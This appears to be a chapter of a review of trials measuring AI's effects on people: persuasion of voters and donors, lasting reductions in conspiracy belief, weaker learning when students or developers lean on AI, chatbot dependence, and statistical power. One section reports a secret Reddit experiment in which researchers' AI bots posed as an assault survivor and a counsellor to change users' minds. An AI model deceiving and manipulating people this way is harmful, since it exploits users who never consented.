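Salvi and colleagues' human debaters were online workers with a few minutes to prepare. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) looked for stronger human opponents for AI. They held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change people's minds, and invited the best 10% back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, paid them to research the issues for about eight hours, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

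| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They may have improved slightly, by 1.0 point, but the interval runs from −0.5 to +2.5.

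The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the team made the AI write about 51 words and take about 92 seconds per reply, its effect matched the coached debaters' almost exactly. The conversations were typed, which favours a fast writer. A debater or canvasser might do better face to face, where long lists of facts are harder to deliver.

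The team also tested donations, because participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found that conversations with AI could lead people to act on political causes.

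*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a different result with ChatGPT-5.5. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision first with ChatGPT or with another participant. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how much they chose to give. With about 150 people per group, the trial could have missed a modest effect. An adviser who helps someone decide may also push less than a fundraiser.

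### Voters in three countries

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated the candidates and then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them. Among the 2,306 US participants, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people who talked to a chatbot supporting the side they opposed moved about ten points. Opinions of Trump and Harris may have been harder to change.

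These figures aren't directly comparable with the effect of political advertising, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai. The advertising figure counts votes, whereas the four points are on a scale of how much people favour a candidate, and someone who goes from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes the same way. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* gives figures closer to votes, with about one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reporting a change in voting intention. Actual votes would be harder to measure because ballots are secret.

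### How long the change lasts

When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted participants after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month.

Beliefs in conspiracy theories seem to return more slowly after persuasion. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while the control group discussed a neutral topic with it. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the control group, belief fell by about 1% to 3% of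 its starting level.

The team followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

In June 2026, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* warned *Science* readers that the study's researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and they still report a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and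 his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments, which is more reassuring than the corrected data.

It is unclear why some effects last longer than others. A conspiracy theory may depend on a few specific claims, so someone who has seen those refuted has less reason to return to it, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and candidates. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,724 Americans in which a chatbot also raised belief in conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. A corrective conversation reversed the change.

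### Fast trials and slow questions

The 91,000 conversations in the largest study took about nine minutes each, or roughly 14,000 hours in total. The eight-week biology trial scheduled up to 24,000 hours of laboratory time for 153 people. Persuasion trials recruit from websites whose members are already waiting for paid studies, and thousands can take part at once because no one needs a laboratory bench or a supervisor. The conversations are also cheap. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports paying people $2.50 in early 2026 for a text conversation that took a median of about nine minutes.

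How long a persuasion trial takes depends partly on what the chatbot is compared with. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could test a chatbot at any hour, but they needed three weeks to find persuasive online workers and gave the elite debaters three weeks' notice. Recruiting more people doesn't shorten a month-long follow-up, and a trial tied to an election campaign has to wait for election day.

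Paid participants give a chatbot their attention, which a campaign would have to win. Suppose a campaign invites 1,000 people to chat with its AI, and 50 of them do. If the conversation moves those 50 by 10 points and 40% of the change survives a month, then

average effect on everyone invited = 5% × 10 points = 0.5 points

average effect after a month = 0.5 × 40% = 0.2 points

The 5% is made up. The first line is an intention-to-treat effect, whereas the trials usually report something closer to the 10 points. The people who accept the invitation may also be those who already agree with the campaign.

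Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people would willingly hold long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Their participants stayed for seven turns on average, though they could have stopped after two for the same pay, so boredom is not the only obstacle to such discussions. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid, sometimes about politics, and a company could reach its users by changing how its chatbot answers, without inviting them to a discussion.

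Opponents in a real campaign would also respond, and they would have every reason to warn people about AI persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave some protection.

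### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers can avoid using paid participants by experimenting on people who don't know they are taking part. A team from the University of Zurich did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported in April 2025 that the team's bots had posted more than a thousand comments. Some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

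According to iAfrica, the instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. Human commenters choose which posts to answer, so this comparison was not randomized.

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. Their rules banned undisclosed AI, and they called the experiment "psychological manipulation", as The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports. Users had come to talk to people and had no chance to refuse to take part. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules, but eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes them as saying that the topic's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind".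 They also pointed out that their university's ethics committee had approved the experiment.

The university at first stood by that approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had worked (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action.

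People can consent to a trial without knowing which arm they are in. Salvi and colleagues' participants agreed to an experiment, debated without being told whether their opponent was human, and learned the answer afterwards. But they knew they were in a study and were paid to stay, so this design cannot show how people react to AI comments they come across in everyday life.

### Scoring persuasion without new participants

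The Reddit moderators accepted an OpenAI experiment that used an offline archive of the same forum, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, so they did not object to research in general. Researchers can use an archive to see which human arguments changed someone's mind without exposing users to an AI, but they cannot use it to tell whether a new AI argument would have worked on the same person.

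Another option is to have a model rate the arguments, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did with a reward model. They tested whether the replies it preferred moved real people more. With the open models, those replies moved people 2.3 points more. With the companies' own models, the gain was about zero in one experiment and 0.8 points in the next. The drafts from those models may have been too alike for the choice to matter, or the reward model may be poor at ranking arguments that are all fairly good. In either case, its score would be of limited use for comparing the strongest chatbots.

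Across the eight sets of instructions, the number of checkable claims correlated with persuasion at 0.76, but the interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

The coached debaters provide a rough check on this measure. They made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, so at 0.3 points per claim they should have become about 0.5 points more persuasive. The measured gain was 1.0 point, with an interval wide enough to include both that prediction and no gain.

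These measures also share the limits of the trials they are based on. The reward model was trained on data from people who were paid to talk to a chatbot for at least two turns, so the data include no one who ignored the first message.

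## Effects that appear only after weeks of use

A second survey a month later can show whether persuasion lasts, but other effects develop only while people keep using an AI. Users get better at working with the tool, and their early enthusiasm fades. They may lose a skill that the AI supplies or never learn it, and some may come to depend on a chatbot emotionally. A one-hour session that measures only speed or quality misses these effects. Longer trials can measure them, but participants drop out, people in the control arm start using AI, and some outcomes take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

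### Practice and novelty

The benefit of an AI should grow as people get more practice with it and shrink as the novelty fades. To see either effect, researchers have to compare the AI arm with the control arm at several times during the trial, because a single average mixes early and late use. Even then, the two effects can cancel out. Suppose AI users do 10% more work than the control arm in the first week, and 4 percentage points of that come from the extra effort people make with something new. If that effort has gone by the tenth week but practice has added 4 points, the gap is still 10%.

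Staggered start dates help separate the effects of experience with an AI from the effects of improvements to the model. If half the participants get the AI in week one and the rest in week six, both groups have the same version in week seven but different amounts of experience with it. The difference between their results is the net effect of practice and novelty. The anonymous manufacturer in the Copilot rollouts staggered its dates, but its results were too noisy for this comparison.

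In the M365 Copilot trial, use declined modestly after the first weeks, as one would expect if novelty played some part. METR, however, found little sign of learning when it left out each developer's first tasks with AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI cut the time for a programming task by about 56% for habitual users, against a median saving of 31% for all AI users. But the trial did not randomly assign habitual use, and people who benefit a lot from AI are more likely to become habitual users.

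The best evidence on novelty effects with coding agents also comes from a study without random assignment. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers when the company introduced Claude Code and a similar GitHub agent in early 2026. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than Savelieva estimates they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted for all four months studied. This makes a pure novelty effect unlikely, but the 24% could be inflated if engineers adopted an agent when they were about to start a busy project.

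### Good practice scores, worse tests

To find out whether people learn less with AI, researchers have to test them without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some without AI. All of them then took a test without AI.

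KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the students who practised without AI:

| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% worse |
| ChatGPT that gave only hints | 127% more | No difference |

Judging by the practice scores alone, both tools helped, and the version with hints helped a great deal. The problems must also have been hard for these students, because a gain of 127% is possible only if the group without AI solved at most 100 ÷ 2.27 ≈ 44% of them. The students therefore had good reason to ask a chatbot for the answer.

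The hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable learning, even though the students solved more than twice as many problems. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned, much as METR's developers wrongly thought they had been faster.

A test soon after practice can't show whether the gap would last. Students who did badly might catch up before their final exams, or fall further behind because later topics build on the ones they missed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) designed a trial to measure whether effects last. Undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then take tests without it immediately and a week later.

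### Learning a new coding library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with adults at Anthropic. They recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

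The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although it is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was also about two minutes faster, which could easily be due to chance. The time limit probably hid some of the time saved, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

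Keeping AI out of the control arm took several attempts, even for such a short session. In the first pilot, 35% of control participants used AI. In the second, about 25% did despite an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens, and saw no further cheating.

The session took at most 75 minutes, and the quiz followed the coding by a few minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't settle the effect on long-term skill. The trial is still relevant because people learn new tools in sessions like this one. A developer who doesn't understand the library after the first hour can learn it later, but will have fewer occasions to if the AI keeps doing the work. A trial of the same length that measured only productivity would have recorded a two-minute time saving and missed the difference in understanding.

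The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
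| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked the assistant only conceptual questions scored about as well as the control arm and finished a little sooner, which suggests that people can use AI without learning less. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and developers curious enough to ask why the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway. To rule this out, a trial would have to assign how people use the assistant, as Bastani and colleagues did by giving some students a chatbot that withheld answers.

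The largest gap between the arms was in debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control arm ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. They expect coding agents to reduce learning further, since users of an agent don't have to work out what to ask.

Shen and Tamkin argue that a quiz without AI measures a skill developers will need even if they always have AI, because people have to understand code to catch an AI's mistakes. Their quiz covers the right skills for this argument, but they didn't test whether low scorers miss more mistakes in AI-written code. Someone who expects AI to check its own code better than a junior developer could accept the result without worrying about it.

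Bastani and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new. But to measure deskilling, the loss of an ability people already have, researchers would need to test experienced people without AI, randomly assign them to work with or without it for months, and then test them again without it. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background could do data science tasks with AI but not after losing access to it. Those consultants failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

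Online records can cover months of ordinary use, but they are weaker evidence of cause than a trial. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) analyses how successive groups of users practise and finds a shift towards a style that resembles practice with AI. The paper concedes that this doesn't establish AI as the cause, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's small trial for causal evidence.

### When another developer takes over the code

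AI can also affect people who never used it, such as a developer who extends a program that a colleague wrote with AI. Borg and colleagues tested this with volunteers, nearly all of them professional developers, between October 2024 and January 2025. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a small web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, the team gave each new developer a randomly chosen program from the first stage to extend without AI.

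Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so code written with AI could be considerably easier to extend or somewhat harder. Automated code quality scores did not differ significantly either.

The interval is wide partly because so many people dropped out. Of 449 volunteers, 151 finished. The team wanted at least 128 people in the second stage, but only 75 of the 225 assigned to it finished. Dropout could also bias the result. If messy code made people give up, the remaining times would come mostly from developers with cleaner code or more patience. The team invited about three people for each program, and 40 finished with AI-written code and 35 with the other kind, so dropout doesn't appear to have been higher in one arm. But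 the kinds of people who dropped out could still have differed between the arms.

The timing was also less reliable because participants worked at home for no pay. Nearly half of them took breaks, so the team replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

Borg and colleagues randomized who received which code, but not who wrote it with AI. Volunteers used AI only if they preferred to, because people who work the way they like have less reason to break the rules. The second stage therefore compares code by people who preferred AI with code by everyone else. The AI users included more beginners in Java, the language of the application, so the team had to adjust for skill statistically.

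A single handover is also a short test of maintenance, since developers may change a real product hundreds of times. The median AI user added fewer lines than the median non-user, but four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. Somebody has to read and test those extra lines for years, and little of that work falls within the next developer's afternoon. Borg and colleagues cite an observational analysis by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects that had adopted the Cursor editor. Development sped up, but the code became more complex and set off more automated warnings. Most of the tools in the trial predate coding agents, so the trial provides little evidence about code an agent writes almost entirely alone.

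### Four weeks of daily chatbot use

To measure emotional dependence, researchers need to ask the same people the same questions before and after weeks of use, and compare them with people who didn't use the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, questioned people before and after use but had no comparison group of non-users. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

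Participants filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, meaning how much they felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they would be without it. Across all groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues don't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every group used a chatbot and holidays or the season could explain both changes.

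Random assignment allows comparisons between versions. At equal daily use, participants with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 dependence scale than those with text, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. These differences are small compared with the typical variation between people at the start of the trial, which was about 0.7 points.

The qualifier "at equal daily use" also weakens the comparison. People with the engaging voice talked to ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for text. Six minutes a day was therefore about average for the engaging voice but unusually high for text. Random assignment made the whole groups comparable, but not the subsets with equal use. If longer conversations increase dependence, an engaging voice may increase it by keeping people talking, and adjusting for use removes that part of the effect.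 An intention-to-treat comparison without that adjustment would include it.

Most worryingly, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the trial did not randomly assign anyone to heavy use, so some people might have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly.

Fang and colleagues' participants also differed from the people researchers worry about most. Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 out of 5, and 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner. Those who had used one tended to become more dependent. An average over nearly a thousand mostly unaffected people could easily hide serious harm to a few. Because participants had to chat every day, the trial also can't show who would have lost interest after a week and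 who would have found it hard to stop.

It would be hard to recruit a control group that doesn't use a chatbot, since almost half of these participants already used ChatGPT several times a week. Researchers could instead randomly encourage some regular users to cut back, then compare everyone who was encouraged with everyone who wasn't. That would show what happens to people who reduce their use when asked, but probably not to those too attached to try.

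### More projects, but not yet more papers

Research is slow enough that even six months is a short trial. In the trial Anthropic launched in March 2026, social scientists given Claude Code had started 14% more projects than the control group after six months, but had not submitted or posted more papers. In the recruitment notice, Lyttelton and Wilmers asked participants for a recent paper and for survey answers at the start and after three and six months.

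The trial may have been too short to show an increase in papers. If a project takes a year to become a paper, nearly every paper that participants posted during the trial came from work they had begun before it, and free access could have affected only the last stages. The extra projects may also stall, because writing and responding to criticism take time that faster data analysis doesn't save. Software companies have had a similar problem. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of code changes, so part of the gain in coding never became finished software. Faster analysis may also lead researchers to start weaker projects that they later abandon. These explanations would lead to different numbers of papers in 2027 and 2028, but the same number after six months.

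Researchers could keep counting papers from public records for years without needing survey responses, but the control group is already adopting the same tools. Among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. If nobody stopped, a quarter of those who weren't regular users in March were by October, though some of that rise may come from the free access. Everyone who read the notice also learned that the trial was about Claude Code, which may have led some people in the control group to try it.

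Control participants used AI for much of the same work anyway:

| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Checking that results hold up | 39% | 28% |

Besides inducing some people to use AI, free access probably changed how existing users worked, for example by moving them from a chatbot to an agent. The survey answers in the table count both as using AI, so dividing the 14% by the difference in use, the approach used for the workplace rollouts, can't give the effect on people whom the offer induced to use AI. Even with the largest gap in the table, 11 percentage points, the result would mean that those people more than doubled the number of projects they started, which is hard to believe.

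Anthropic also followed around 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own before the trial. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher. Productive researchers may adopt new tools earlier, so without the trial, this comparison could have made agents look more useful than they are. But the early adopters had also used agents for longer than the trial's participants, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit that takes more than six months to appear.

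## What small trials can and cannot detect

Anthropic's trial with social scientists found no increase in papers after six months, and the eight-week biology trial found no increase in the share of novices who finished. A null result can occur because AI made no difference or because the trial had too few participants to detect the difference. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and a trial's minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect it would detect with that probability.

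### How many people a trial needs

When each participant either succeeds or fails, the trial compares two success rates, p1 and p2. With n people in each arm, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ n. A measured gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the measured gap below the line half the time. A true gap 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of detection to 80%. Setting the true gap equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives the sample size for each arm:

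n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The gap is squared, so detecting half the gap takes roughly four times as many people.

In the biology trial, 6.6% of the control arm completed all three core tasks. To detect a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%, a trial would need

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317 people per arm

| Success rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% | People needed per arm |
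|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 times | about 1,640 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 317 |
| 22% | 3.3 times | 77 |
| 25% | 3.8 times | 58 |

The trial had 77 people with AI and 76 without it, so it would usually have detected a rise to about 22%, but not a doubling.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish, 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm. About 75 people per arm would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But only 18% of the control arm assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, when they had assumed 58.5% and 42%. Detecting a doubling from 18.8% takes 86 people per arm, so the low success rate alone meant that detecting a doubling would take nearly four times as many people. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had also overestimated success, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

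After the trial, the team calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a success rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%). These chances are somewhat higher than the formula implies because the team used a one-sided test. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, since calculating a sensible sample size requires knowing roughly how many people will succeed unaided.

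### 246 tasks from 16 developers

The formula also assumes that observations are independent. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, but they came from only 16 developers, and two tasks by the same person tend to resemble each other. Statisticians measure the cost of this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of tasks per developer, and r is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between developers. METR's developers did about 15.4 tasks each. If r were 0.2, the design effect would be

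1 + 14.4 × 0.2 ≈ 3.9

If METR had randomized developers instead of tasks, so that each developer worked either always or never with AI, its 246 tasks would have provided only about as much information as 246 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 63 independent tasks. This calculation uses a correlation of 0.2 between tasks done by the same developer. Collecting more tasks from the same 16 developers would have helped little, because even an unlimited number would have provided at most as much information as 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80 independent tasks.

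METR randomized tasks instead, which cancels out the differences in speed between developers. With r at 0.2, those differences make up 20% of the variation, so only the other 80% is left as noise. If AI affects everyone equally, the comparison is slightly more precise than one with 246 independent tasks.

The developers' forecasts removed more noise. A forecast that correlates with actual times at about 0.6 accounts for roughly 0.6² = 36% of the variation in those times. Becker and colleagues found that, once they had adjusted for the forecasts, knowing who had done a task explained little more of the variation.

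Randomizing tasks doesn't show how AI would affect other developers. Suppose AI's true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average effect among 16 of them would then typically differ from the average among all similar developers by about 20 ÷ √16 = 5 points, however many tasks each one did. Becker and colleagues' main confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty. They accept that anyone treating the 16 as a random sample should allow for clustering by developer. When they did so with the standard method, the interval was similar.

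### Why small trials exaggerate

Suppose AI really raises the completion rate in the biology trial from 6.6% to 9.2%, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. With 76 people per arm, the standard error of the gap is about 4.4 points, so the trial can reach significance only if it measures a gap of at least

1.96 × 4.4 ≈ 8.6 points

That would happen about 9% of the time, and every time the trial would overstate the benefit more than threefold. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, because it can happen even when the researchers do nothing wrong. A small trial reaches significance only when luck adds to the true effect, and people are more likely to publish and remember significant results. The problem mostly disappears with enough participants. If AI doubled the completion rate and the trial had 317 people per arm, significant results would overstate the gap by only about an eighth on average.

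The 2022 web server exercise with Copilot may have exaggerated the time saved. Its confidence interval ran from 21% to 89% less time, which implies a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so a measured saving below about 34% would not have been statistically significant. If the true saving had been 21%, as in Google's exercise, the trial could have reached significance only by overstating it by more than half. Exaggeration is therefore another possible reason why the two exercises found different savings.

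Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that when other teams repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, they typically find effects less than half as large. A researcher who plans a new trial around a published effect twice the true size will recruit about a quarter of the participants needed. Kelly and colleagues therefore advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better guide.

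Picking out the largest of many estimates exaggerates the effect in the same way. In METR's follow-up, the largest estimated saving among several dozen developers was 25%, and some of that developer's lead is probably luck. TFD reduced the problem by using a model that pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, but it reported no range of uncertainty for any of the estimates.

### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

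The biology trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, so its null result doesn't rule out that AI doubled it.

To claim that AI makes no important difference, a team needs an equivalence test, which Kelly and colleagues suggest for effects that may be small or absent. The team chooses in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the whole interval lies below it. If a doubling is the smallest increase that matters, the biology trial fails this test because its interval for the ratio of completion rates extends to 2.62. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 220 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

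The conventional settings also allow a 20% chance of missing an effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm, which implies that a miss is less serious. Researchers looking for a danger may prefer 90% power, which takes about a third more people.

### Five researchers and twenty papers

A small trial can give a precise answer if each participant works under both conditions and the effect is large. To detect a 0.4 standard deviation improvement in scores from AI, a trial with separate arms needs 98 people in each, or 196 in total. If everyone instead does one task with AI and one without it, and the two scores correlate at 0.6 across people, 39 people are enough. This design doesn't work when the outcome is a lasting skill, such as growing cells, because someone who has learned the skill under one condition can't start as a beginner under the other.

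*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with only five participants. The team had been studying CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results by rerunning the papers' code. The best agents were solving nearly every task, so the benchmark could no longer rank them by accuracy, and the team wanted to know how much the agents helped people.

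Five of the authors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Each attempted ten papers, five with a coding agent running GPT-5.4 and five with ordinary web search but no AI, and every paper had at least one attempt of each kind. This made 50 sessions, each with a limit of three hours. The team analysed the times with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × condition + paper + researcher + error

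The paper term accounts for some papers being harder than others, and the researcher term accounts for some people being slower. The estimated β for working without AI was 0.7485, so sessions without AI took about e^0.7485 ≈ 2.1 times as long as sessions with AI.

The standard error was 0.092, which the team calculated in a way that allows for sessions by the same researcher being alike. With so few researchers, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and the right one is about 2.9:

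0.7485 ± 2.9 × 0.092, or about 1.6 to 2.8 times as long

The p-value is 0.0018, which meets even the 0.5% threshold that Kelly and colleagues want for new claims. The estimate is also about eight standard errors from zero, far more than significance required, so luck probably didn't inflate it much. But a smaller effect, such as sessions without AI taking 20% longer, would not have been significant in the same trial.

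The low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out bias. The participants co-wrote the paper and knew when they were working with the agent, so they may have tried harder in one condition than in the other. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this and have published detailed logs of the sessions. The time limit also probably made the measured ratio of 2.1 too low, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached it and none of the sessions with AI did.

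The result also covers a narrow kind of work. The team chose papers with available code and data that needed less than about 45 minutes of computing time, and the machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may have been easier to run than most. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything after a person started it, so the trial mostly compares a person with an agent. The trial measured speed, but the team had no independently verified answers to check the results against. People who rerun code by hand may also learn something about it, which the timings don't measure.

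Nadgir and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent helped more in one field than in another. This limit is common because a trial needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference between two groups' effects as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Each group's effect is estimated from only half the data, and the difference between them includes the uncertainty of both.

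### Other remedies and what they cost

Researchers can measure partial progress, which is more common than full success and so can be studied with fewer people. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase takes about 1,640 people per arm when 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, but only about 150 when 40% does. Hong and colleagues had preregistered an easier milestone for each task, but most milestones came late in the work and couldn't distinguish people who had made a good start from people who had barely begun. Reliably detecting the difference they observed in cell culture, the task on which AI seemed to help most, would still have taken about 200 people per arm. Partial progress may also matter less, because someone can get halfway to producing a virus without producing one.

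A second option is to analyse several outcomes together. Hong and colleagues' Bayesian model estimates AI's effect on each task, but pulls the estimates towards their average, so each task borrows information from the others. This changed the result for the main outcome considerably:

| Method | Completion rate with AI ÷ without AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
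| Combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the second interval is about half as wide. A direct comparison would need roughly four times as many participants to produce an interval that narrow. The extra precision comes from assuming that AI's effect on one task helps predict its effect on another. That assumption is doubtful here because the chatbots seem to have helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA. The team's alternative statistical models also gave different estimates for individual tasks.

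Recruiting similar people reduces noise but makes the result apply less widely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* favours varied participants because they show how different people use AI, but says the larger samples this requires might not be feasible. Staff must also watch every participant directly, both for safety and to collect data, so each extra person adds to the cost. The paper expects most such studies to use college students.

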